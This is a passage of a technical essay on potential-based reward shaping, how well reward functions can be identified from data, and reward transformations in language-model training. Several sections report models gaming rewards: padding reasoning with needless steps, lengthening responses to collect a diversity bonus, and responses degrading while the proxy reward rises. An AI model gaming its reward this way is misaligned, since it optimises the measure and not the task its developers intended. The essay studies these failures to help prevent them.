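| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each return in the last column is exactly 2 above its unshaped value, because −Φ(*s*₀) = 2.

Wiewiora writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping. This holds for the example in this table even though a single lap earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, because the lap delays the shaping rewards that follow. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects shaping rewards worth 2. An agent that first makes one lap collects 0.38 and then the same rewards two steps later, when they are worth only 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so its total is also 2.

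Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount γ inside the formula. The simplest repair to the original bonus, which also leaves it out, is to subtract 1 for each step back. This stops the shuttling in this example. But suppose the "goal" is really a trap that gives a reward of −0.5 on entry, so the agent should stay away and earn 0. With the simple repair, walking into the trap earns 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.45 and standing still earns 0. With γ included, walking in earns 1.55 and standing still earns 2, so the agent does best by staying out even though the potential is highest at the trap.

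### Detours and endpoints

When γ = 1, the extra reward for each step is Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), so the total over any route is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Similarly, a hiker's net gain in height depends only on where the walk begins and ends, and wandering in between doesn't increase it.

Conversely, with no discounting, an added reward is potential-based if its total always depends only on a route's endpoints and every state can be reached from some base state. Let Φ(*s*) be the total along any route from the base to *s*, which is the same for every such route. A route to *s* followed by one step to *s′* is a route to *s′*, so Φ(*s′*) = Φ(*s*) + *F*(*s*, *s′*). The added reward for the step, *F*(*s*, *s′*), is therefore Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), which is the potential form.

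If the total reward along a path depends only on its endpoints, the total around any loop is zero. Going round a loop twice has the same endpoints as going round once, so a loop total of *x* must satisfy 2*x* = *x*. Parr uses this as the intuition for the whole theorem, because an agent that gains no net reward from any loop has no reason to ride the bicycle in circles or make the robot vibrate.

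A detour counts as an easy change under the working test if the agent still reaches its destination and the time taken doesn't matter. A potential-based reward with γ = 1 survives every detour because its total depends only on the endpoints, which a detour doesn't change. Almost any detour changes the total bonus in the bicycle example. Ng and colleagues don't present their theorem in terms of the working test.

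### Could another kind of bonus be safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without the potential form changes the optimal policy in some task. They choose the task after the added reward is fixed, so the result applies to a designer who does not know in advance how the environment responds to actions or what the base reward will be. *Reward Shaping* notes that the original proof also needed a technical assumption about the environment's dynamics, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022.

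Without discounting, a bonus that adds up to anything other than zero around some loop will mislead the robot on some task. If the total is positive, one such task offers a single finite prize away from the loop and enough time for the robot to collect more by circling than the prize is worth. If the total is negative, one such task rewards the robot for patrolling the loop, but by slightly less per lap than the bonus takes away, so the robot would stop patrolling.

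A designer who knows the task can safely use a wider range of bonuses. If the goal in the example is worth 4 instead of 3, walking straight earns 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is more than the 5.26 from shuttling. The bonus of 1 per step closer is harmless whenever the goal is worth more than about 3.74. But the designer has to know the goal's value to rely on this, and the bonus stops being safe if someone later lowers that value below the threshold.

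Another common precaution is giving each bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions generated by language models, points out that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs. It adds that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids this but can still change what the agent prefers. Suppose a flag stands one step behind the agent and three steps from the goal, and touching it earns a one-time bonus. Fetching the flag first delays the goal by two steps, which lowers the goal's value from 2.7 to 2.19. Any bonus above about 0.51 is enough to send the agent the wrong way. A potential-based version would have to take the bonus back before the run ended.

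Designers can also phase out the extra rewards during training, so that the agent is pursuing the original objective by the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that does this.

### How a run ends

The proof for γ below 1 assumes that the run continues forever, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) vanishes. Most training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so the term remains. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes that the agent can then change the term by influencing where the run ends.

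Shaping that is harmless in an endless run can make the trap the better choice when the trainers cut runs short. Suppose they stop every run after two steps. Entering the trap still earns 1.55, but standing still now earns only 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, because the run ends before the agent has collected the rest of the 2 it would earn in an endless run.

Grześ (2017) fixes this by treating the potential as zero when a run ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the intuition that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. With a final potential of zero, the last step of standing still gives a reward of 0 − (−2) = 2. The return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2, as it was in the endless run, and the agent again avoids the trap. The same condition applies to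 undiscounted tasks that end in a fixed terminal state.

Some researchers give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a task that rewards only reaching the goal, a final potential of zero gives every run that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore does not set final potentials to zero, which may change the optimal policy but has a stronger effect on learning speed. This trade is reasonable if someone later checks the agent on the original reward, but riskier otherwise.

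### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training, but papers seem to disagree about whether the standard guarantee still holds. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which gets its potentials from a model that interprets images, relies on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result that the guarantee holds even when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy are updated together.

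If a state's potential changes while the agent is in it, the agent can gain reward from a round trip unless the formula subtracts the same potential on exit that it added on entry. Suppose γ = 1, a hallway has potential 0 and a room has potential 5. The agent enters the room and receives a reward of 5. While it is inside, an update lowers the room's potential to 2. Subtracting the new potential when the agent leaves gives a net reward of 3 for the round trip, while subtracting the original 5 gives 0. Devlin and Kudenko's version of the formula subtracts the original value by recording the time at which each potential was evaluated, so the sum telescopes as before.

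Accounting for shaping rewards correctly is harder in modern training, where an algorithm may store old steps and learn from them again after the potential has changed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists this reuse among the features of modern systems that make the guarantee conditional, and leaves open how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability.

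### What shaping does to learning

Potential-based rewards do not change the best policy, but they change how quickly the agent finds it. Wiewiora explained this by showing that shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial value estimates.

Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm nudges the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Take one agent that receives shaping rewards, and a second that receives none but starts with Φ(*s*) added to every Q-value in state *s*. For the first agent, the error that drives the update is

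*r* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ max *Q*(*s′*, ·) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The second agent's Q-values are higher by Φ(*s′*) in the next state and by Φ(*s*) in the current one, so its error contains the same two extra terms as the first agent's. Given the same experiences, both agents always make identical updates. In any state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action. Nearly all common ways of choosing an action depend only on how Q-values differ between actions, so the two agents also behave identically.

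So a potential acts as an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience can correct. A good estimate saves a lot of learning time. If Φ(*s*) equals the best return available from *s*, then the best shaped return is zero from every state and there is little left to learn. Designers can try to approximate this potential. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected return from traveling to the goal.

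A bad potential can slow learning, even though the guarantee holds. Wiewiora points out that when the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to reach the goal for the first time. The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent with limited training time may never find that policy.

### When the base reward is wrong

Shaping preserves the order of policies even when that order is bad. The parcel robot in the earlier example earned 7.29 for going straight to the pressure mat and 6.56 for fetching the parcel first. If its designer adds a potential equal to minus the number of moves to the corner, the starting potential is −4 and both returns rise by 4, to 11.29 and 10.56. A potential that also takes account of the parcel might lead the robot to pick it up more often early in training, but leaving it behind would still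 earn 0.73 more.

Likewise, if circling the lagoon earns the boat in CoastRunners the highest score, it still earns the highest return after any potential-based reward is added. The researchers could instead have made finishing the race the base reward and treated the targets only as guidance. They could then have replaced the targets with a potential that rises along the course, and circling would have earned nothing extra. But they could not have derived this choice from the theorem, which takes the base reward as given.

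### Shaping in language-model training

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same problem, with text in place of a path. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and each action as adding a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model usually receives a single reward when the response is complete. Nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, so a potential-based reward depends only on the prompt and the finished response.

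Models can collect more reward by writing extra steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), rewarding a model with the sum of its step scores led it to write more "thinking" steps and fewer that advanced the solution. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the reward included the fraction of steps graded correct, and models learned to raise it by breaking simple operations into many sub-steps. Rewarding the change in score avoids the first problem. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) scores the evidence a search agent has collected after every turn and rewards the agent with the difference from the previous score. Another search that finds nothing useful adds no reward, and the total reward equals the final score minus the first.

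GRPO, a widely used training method that judges only whole responses, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If the final potential is zero, shaping adds the same total to every response, equal to the negative of the prompt's potential. Subtracting the average removes this total, so shaping that meets the conditions of the theorem has no effect on this kind of training. Shaping can matter only when the algorithm gives credit to individual steps or when the designer breaks the conditions.

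Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use a potential that is not zero at the end of a response. They wanted a model to explore different ways of solving mathematics problems, so they based the potential on how much a response differs from the others in its group. They state a theorem that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In their own calculation, however, the step rewards add up to the diversity of the finished response, apart from a discount. A final potential of zero would have removed that term. Because the term remains, the method in effect gives an ordinary bonus for being different.

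Their experiments are consistent with this reading. When they gave the bonus to wrong responses as well as correct ones, the model wrote increasingly long responses to collect it, and its test results fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses worked much better. The best version averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 40.7 for a version of GRPO without the bonus. So the bonus was useful, but tying it to correctness provided the protection. That protection is still incomplete, because if the bonus were worth 0.2, a varied style that is right 90% of the time would average 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, while a uniform style that is always right would average 1.

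In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train agents to repair software and reward each step by the change in a potential. One part of the potential is the share of relevant files the agent has seen. A file counts 0.2 when its path appears in search results and 1 when the agent has read its contents, and reading it again adds nothing. The other part rises with the share of failing tests the agent has fixed and falls if the agent breaks tests that used to pass. An agent that breaks a passing test and then repairs it loses reward and then regains the same amount.

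The trained agent solved an average of 63.8% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.4% when Cui and colleagues removed the step credit and kept the reward for the final result. It also took about 82 turns per task instead of 116, so it was evidently not adding needless turns. An agent could still collect the credit for reading files by opening every file in the project, because a potential difference only prevents it from collecting the same credit repeatedly. That part of the potential has a weight of only 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for solving the task.

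The method departs from the theorem in several ways. The potential at the end of a run is not zero, so a failed attempt keeps some partial credit. Each step also receives a share of the credit from later steps. If an agent breaks something worth *x* and repairs it on the next step, the first step receives −0.82*x* and the second receives *x*, so the two no longer cancel. Sharing credit seems to help, because removing it lowered the score to 61.4%.

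A second version, for agents that write whole software projects, gives a step credit for at most three newly passing tests and penalizes it for at most six newly failing ones. An agent that breaks twelve tests in one step and repairs them three at a time loses 6 and gains 12, so the loop again yields a net reward. The formula allows this loop, but there is no sign in the results that agents learned it. On the benchmark Doc2Repo, agents trained this way took fewer turns than those trained with GRPO and scored higher, 54.7 against 51.3. One likely reason agents would avoid the loop is that the training assigns credit step by step, so the step that breaks the tests is still penalized heavily.

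Other work from 2026 treats the theorem more cautiously. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* concerns models that write proofs for a program to check. It describes an ideal potential that rises as long as the proof is sound and collapses at the first error, but uses it only as a model of good credit for each step and claims no formal guarantee. *Length Value Model* proposes a potential based on the predicted length of a response, and contrasts it with a direct penalty on length, which changes the training objective. If the theorem's conditions hold, the potential cannot make shorter answers optimal, so a developer who wants shorter answers still needs the penalty.

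*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, proves the theorem for runs of fixed length with a final potential of zero. Its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the finished task. Yang and colleagues argue that a sparse reward like this is harder to game because every shaping term gives the model something new to exploit.

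## Which features of a reward function are real and which are arbitrary?

Potential-based shaping can change the reward for every step an agent takes without changing its best policy. The numbers in a reward function must therefore be partly conventional, like the zero of a thermometer. To find out which part, we can treat the reward as a scale and ask what determines it. Just as comparisons between rods determine a scale of length, the behaviour or judgements that a reward is supposed to explain determine the reward scale.

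### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Researchers often infer a reward function from data, such as expert demonstrations or people's judgments of which of two runs is better, instead of writing it by hand. Many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much the reward function can vary while still fitting each common kind of data.

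Reward functions can be grouped by any object computed from them, such as their optimal policies or their ranking of runs, so that all the functions in a group yield the same object. A change of reward that stays inside a group is an invariance of the object, or, in measurement theory, an admissible transformation.

Someone learning a reward from the object cannot tell the members of a group apart, but any member is enough to compute the object. A data source is therefore good enough for a purpose exactly when every change to the reward function that leaves the data the same also makes no difference to the purpose. Objects are partially ordered by ambiguity, and one is less ambiguous than another if it divides the reward functions more finely. Anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. If neither of two sources is at least as fine as the other, combining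 them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

Suppose a robot gets a return of 10 for delivering a parcel, 4 for bringing it back to the depot and 0 for losing it.

We can learn very little about these numbers from an optimal policy. If the robot can choose freely among the three outcomes, it delivers the parcel, and it would do the same if returning to the depot were worth 9 or −50. We can't even tell from the policy that losing the parcel is worse than bringing it back. In general, the optimal policies stay the same if we assign any value Ψ(*s*) to each state and choose rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only changes that preserve the set of optimal policies.

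An entropy-regularized policy reveals more about the reward function because training rewards the agent for acting unpredictably as well as for its return, so the agent takes worse actions less often instead of never. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value, including later bonuses for unpredictability, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If β = 1 and the agent takes one action 2.72 times as often as another, the first action's value is higher by 1. The policy therefore reveals the differences in value between actions in the same state. It doesn't reveal a shift that affects all of a state's actions equally, so it can't be used to detect potential-based shaping. The scale of the rewards is known only if β is known, because doubling every reward and halving β produces the same behaviour.

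A judge who compares whole runs and never makes mistakes would rank delivery above the depot and the depot above loss, and the ranking would be the same if the depot were worth 9 instead of 4. Comparing parts of runs can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. With γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, exactly as much as taking the second action once, so the judge reports a tie. Any change to the two rewards breaks the tie unless it multiplies both by the same positive number. Combining steps therefore puts the rewards on a ratio scale, as laying rods end to end does for length. In environments with fewer such combinations, the judge's ranking may stay the same under any increasing change that keeps zero at zero.

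Lotteries provide this extra information without special ties. Suppose the judge is offered a choice between a certain return to the depot and a coin toss between delivery and loss. The toss is worth 5 on average, so the judge prefers it to the depot's 4, but would refuse it if the depot were worth 9. If we adjust the odds, the judge becomes indifferent when the chance of delivery is 40%, so the depot's value lies 40% of the way from loss to delivery.

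John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, those choices follow the average of some utility scale, and any two such scales differ only by a positive affine change. Returns are then on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to the rewards for single steps. Choices between lotteries over complete runs determine these rewards except for a positive scale factor, the rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state. The starting potentials must be equal because shaping lowers each run's return by the potential of its starting state, so unequal potentials would change comparisons between runs that start in different states.

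An agent in an environment with any randomness constantly faces lotteries. If the robot's only route to the customer loses half the parcels, its best action depends on whether the depot is worth 4 or 9, so a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine that action.

### Why a judge who makes mistakes reveals more

Real judges are inconsistent, and a common model treats their mistakes as more likely when two runs are close in value. If the runs have returns *G*₁ and *G*₂, the judge picks the second with probability

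exp(β*G*₂) / (exp(β*G*₁) + exp(β*G*₂)).

With β = 1, a judge picks the better run 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. Someone who sees the same comparison many times can therefore estimate the gap from the percentage. A perfect judge picks the better run every time, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, so its choices don't reveal the size of the gap.

| Evidence | What it determines | What it leaves open |
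|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | The best actions in each state | How much worse the other actions are, and in what order |
| Entropy-regularized policy, β known | Gaps in value between actions in the same state | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its outcomes |
| Perfect comparisons of parts of runs | Order and zero, and in some environments ratios | The unit, and in some environments the size of gaps |
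| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | Ratios of differences between returns | The zero and unit of returns |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs, β known | Differences between returns | The zero of returns |

If the judge also compares parts of runs, noisy comparisons determine the reward for every possible step, because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty run, whose total reward is 0.

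The extra information comes from assuming that a judge's mistakes depend on the size of the reward gap between runs. A judge who errs on one comparison in ten, however far apart the runs are, reveals only their order. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that simple models of human choice never hold exactly. For example, the standard models discount later rewards by a constant factor per step, but much behavioural research finds that people discount differently. If the model is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong even when the observations are accurate.

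### When a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

Much of this ambiguity does no damage within a single environment. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons and demonstrations by an optimal or entropy-regularized agent all contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. The ambiguity can do damage when someone learns the reward in one environment and uses it in another.

Suppose a robot drives down an icy corridor in a simulator. Half the time it gets through and receives a reward of *x*, and half the time it slides into a wall and receives a reward of *y*. Its policy depends only on the average of the two rewards, so if the average is 5, the robot's behaviour is consistent with *x* = *y* = 5, with *x* = 105 and *y* = −95, or with *x* = −95 and *y* = 105.

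Now the robot moves to a real corridor, where it gets through 60% of the time. The expected reward for entering is 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*. The three candidates, which were equivalent in the simulator, now give 5, 25 and −15. More extreme choices of *x* and *y* can produce any number.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between two environments, a reward that fits the first environment perfectly can give the action any expected reward in the second. The theorem covers rewards inferred from optimal policies, from entropy-regularized policies, and from anything else that can be computed from the values of actions. The data alone do not rule out rewards that fit the first environment but are wrong in the second, though a learning method biased toward moderate rewards may avoid them.

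The theorem relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the robot received the same reward for entering the corridor whatever happened next, *x* and *y* would be equal and nothing would be left to redistribute. More varied evidence can also reduce the ambiguity. A judge who compares a run that gets through with one that hits the wall provides information about *x* and *y* separately. So does watching the robot at two levels of ice, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that data from several environments can help. Neither kind of evidence covers outcomes that never occur in the training environment.

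### The free constant in chatbot scores

Developers of language models commonly learn rewards from comparisons. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ for prompt *x* with probability

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

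This is the formula for the noisy judge with β = 1. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt. We can therefore add any number *C*(*x*) to all the scores for a prompt, with a different number for each prompt, without changing the fit to the data. If a reward model gives a poem 3 and a piece of tax advice 1, and they were written for different prompts, we can't conclude that the poem is the better response.

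Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, but the assumed noise gives all prompts the same unit. Developers can therefore compare two chatbots by their arithmetic mean reward on the same prompts, because the arbitrary zeros shift both means by the same amount.

### Selecting an answer and training a model

One of the two main ways a developer can use these scores is best-of-*n* selection, in which the model writes *n* responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so any increasing transformation of them leaves the choice unchanged, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt.

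The alternative is to train the model on the scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for responses move apart. If λ is the weight of the penalty and π₀(*y*) is the original probability of response *y*, the ideal trained model gives the response a probability proportional to

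π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ).

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Doubling the scores is the same as halving λ. But stretching one gap between scores more than another changes the trained model.

Suppose a model gives three responses with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. A second reward model gives the best response 5 instead of 2, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The table shows how often each response appears under best-of-2 selection and after training with λ = 1.

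| Response | Best of 2, either reward model | Trained on 0, 1, 2 | Trained on 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| Middle | 33% | 24% | 2% |
| Best | 56% | 67% | 98% |

Best-of-*n* selection needs only the order of the rewards (an ordinal scale). KL-regularized training also needs the differences between rewards to be meaningful (an interval scale), and its penalty weight must match the reward's unit. If the reward model wrongly puts a large gap between two responses without changing their order, training amplifies the error but selection is unaffected. Both methods still favour a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first.

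### Bending the scale

Any increasing transformation of the reward keeps the ranking, so a developer might look for one that makes training work better. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains why the raw scores are a poor choice. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and prefer a second response to that same answer 99.9% of the time. The two responses' Bradley–Terry scores differ by about 2.3, so with λ = 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. Few people would notice much difference between the responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

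Wang and colleagues propose a different aim. They call a response good if it would beat the reference answer, and they want the trained model to behave like the original model restricted to good responses. The formula for the ideal trained model then requires the reward to be the logarithm of the probability that a response is good:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*_ref)).

Under this reward, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the relative probability by a factor of only 1.01.

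The reference answer is essential because the transformation is nonlinear. Suppose two responses score 1 and 3, and a developer applies log σ without subtracting a reference score. With λ = 1, training favours the second response by a factor of σ(3)/σ(1), or 1.3. Subtracting 3 from both scores fits the comparisons equally well, but changes the factor to σ(0)/σ(−2), or 4.2. A constant that the data don't determine therefore affects how strongly training favours the better response. Subtracting the reference answer's score removes this constant, because it appears in both the response's score and the reference answer's.

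This is the same fix as restating "twice as hot" with the freezing point of water as an explicit reference. Someone still has to justify the choice of reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the original model and aimed for a reference at the 85th percentile of their scores. The reward levels off while responses are still poor if the reference is low, and a very high reference makes the transformation nearly linear, so it has almost no effect.

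In the experiments, the full method beat the raw reward at every distance from the original model, according to both automated judges. Models trained with it were also less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored highly. Subtracting the reference without applying log σ made no difference, as expected from the formula, and applying log σ without subtracting the reference did worse than the raw reward.

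The transformation also changes how scores for different qualities combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum treats them alike. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8 (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.45 × 0.99). If the two judgements are independent for any given response, each product is the probability that the response is good in both respects.

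A related method, PAR (Preference as Reward), leaves out the logarithm. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use σ(*r* − *r*_ref) itself as the reward. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response beats a reference response from the original model, so it always lies between 0 and 1. They trained the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When they trained it on raw scores, the reward kept rising while the model's responses got worse. After one pass through the data, a judge that corrected for length preferred its responses to the original model's only 0.1% of the time. The figure was 70.8% with PAR and 47.6% with the method of Wang and colleagues.

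Centred versions of several curves also did better than uncentred ones. Fu and colleagues say this is because centred scores start near zero, where the curve is steepest and the model learns quickly. The free constant could also explain it, because without a reference each prompt starts at an arbitrary point on the curve.

Much of PAR's success may come from making the rewards small relative to the KL penalty, and less of it from the bend than it seems. A competing method that subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range reached 67.0%. At any given moment, this changes only the zero and the unit of the reward, which has the same effect on the ideal trained model as a heavier KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and improved the responses. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range, which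 always shrinks the rewards less, didn't prevent the collapse.

PAR did little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. Its main advantage was that the model stayed good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which compares each response with its group's average. One of the four base models did not collapse even when trained on raw rewards.

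### Replacing scores with win rates

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes even the dependence on gaps between scores. It replaces a response's score with its calibrated reward, the probability that it outscores a fresh response to the same prompt from the original model, with ties counting as half. In the example with three responses, the calibrated rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, whether the raw scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 5. Calibrated rewards depend on the raw scores only through their order, so changing the free constant or applying any other strictly increasing transformation leaves them unchanged.

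Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt to estimate calibrated rewards. Their error bound implies that, for a given prompt, all the estimates are within about 0.14 of the true values with 95% probability. They also plotted raw scores against ranks for ten random prompts. The relation varied considerably between prompts, so the choice between raw and calibrated rewards matters in practice. Training on calibrated rewards worked better than existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as well on summarization.

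Calibration also helps a developer who plans to use best-of-*n* selection after training. If a response has calibrated reward *c*, selection multiplies its probability by *nc*^(*n*−1). With *n* = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely, and one at the top becomes four times as likely. Only the top of the range matters much, so Balashankar and colleagues trained on a steep function of the calibrated reward, such as exp(10*c*). This raised win rates under best-of-4 selection by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization, compared with the best existing method. To defend against an attacker who tries several times and uses the worst response, they emphasized the bottom of the range instead and gained up to 5%.

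Calibration removes the original gaps between rewards, so the method has to transform the scale in a chosen way. Calibration also gives every prompt roughly the same spread of rewards, from 0 to 1. The difference in reward between the worst and best responses is therefore about the same whether the worst one has a clumsy sentence or recommends a lethal dose. Calibration protects against arbitrary changes in the numbers, but not against easy changes to a response. If adding flattery makes a response outrank better ones, it also raises the calibrated reward.

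### Is a ranking enough?

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. They prove that no algorithm can always select the model a developer would most prefer if it is given only which of two responses to a prompt is better.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B writes the better birthday poem. A hospital and a greeting-card company agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but the hospital prefers model A overall and the company prefers model B. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the model that is worse for its purposes. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. To choose correctly, the algorithm needs the relative value of improvements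 on different prompts, which means rewards that are fixed up to one positive scale factor shared by all prompts and a separate additive constant for each prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model measures how consistently people choose one response over another, although it appears to measure how much they care about the difference. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which gives no direct estimate of how often people would choose each response.

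Whitfill and Slocum instead collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, asking how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than just choosing between the responses. Whitfill and Slocum then compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on choices without a separate reward model, with a version that fits the stated amounts.

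In a small test, labellers gave an overall preference between two models that differed on three prompts. The new method, which uses stated amounts, favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for DPO. In full training on the collected data, the two methods favoured the better response about equally often (51.6% for the new method and 51.1% for DPO). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the amount stated, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. These results fit the argument that the new method should gain on the cases people care about and may lose on the others.

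The evidence for the amounts themselves is weaker. Nobody actually paid, and labellers agreed on only about 67% of a small set of shared examples. The method also assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1 to each person. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This rescaling is harmless for one person's preferences, but it matters when several people's preferences are combined, because it gives someone who cares deeply about most answers the same spread as someone who hardly cares. In a simulated experiment, training with amounts achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, but the labels were exact differences between a reward model's scores, so the result shows the gain from perfectly accurate amounts.

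The theorem is also narrower than the title suggests, because it applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could settle the trade-off between prompts by asking the hospital whether it would rather have the better medical answer or the better poem, which is an ordinary choice that doesn't require any amounts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a whole interval scale from choices of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum used such a question about whole models in a small test, and they suggest choices between lotteries for future work. Comparing whole models is hard in practice because two chatbots differ on a vast number of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two real ones.

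Choices can also reveal more when a researcher makes assumptions. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the average preferences of a population whose members disagree. The standard Bradley–Terry fit can get these badly wrong. Suppose everyone values option B at 0, while 70% of people value option A at 1 and the other 30% value it at −10. The average value of A is −2.3, so the population as a whole is better off with B. But the 70% pick A 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so A wins about 51% of choices and gets the higher score. Making the opponents' dislike of A ten times stronger would barely change the result, because they already reject it almost every time.

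Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual differences are symmetric around the average, the majority's choice always matches the average preference. Their estimator therefore uses only which option wins the majority in each pair, not the margin. If people's values are also weighted sums of measurable features of a response, and the compared responses vary enough, the majority choices determine the average weights up to a common factor. Those weights include the strength of preferences, so under these assumptions binary choices determine an interval scale.

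They tested the method on 200 personas simulated by a language model, without enforcing symmetry. It reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from about 12% to 8%. The method would not correct the result in the example where 30% strongly object, because their differences from the average are far from symmetric and the majority still chooses the option they dislike.

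## Can any imperfect reward be safe from every policy?

Changing the unit of a reward or adding potential-based shaping keeps every policy in the same order. Most proxies differ from the true reward in ways that change the order. A designer might therefore accept a weaker condition, that the proxy never reverses the true order of two policies. Such a proxy could give two policies the same return when their true returns differ, but raising its return would never lower the true return.

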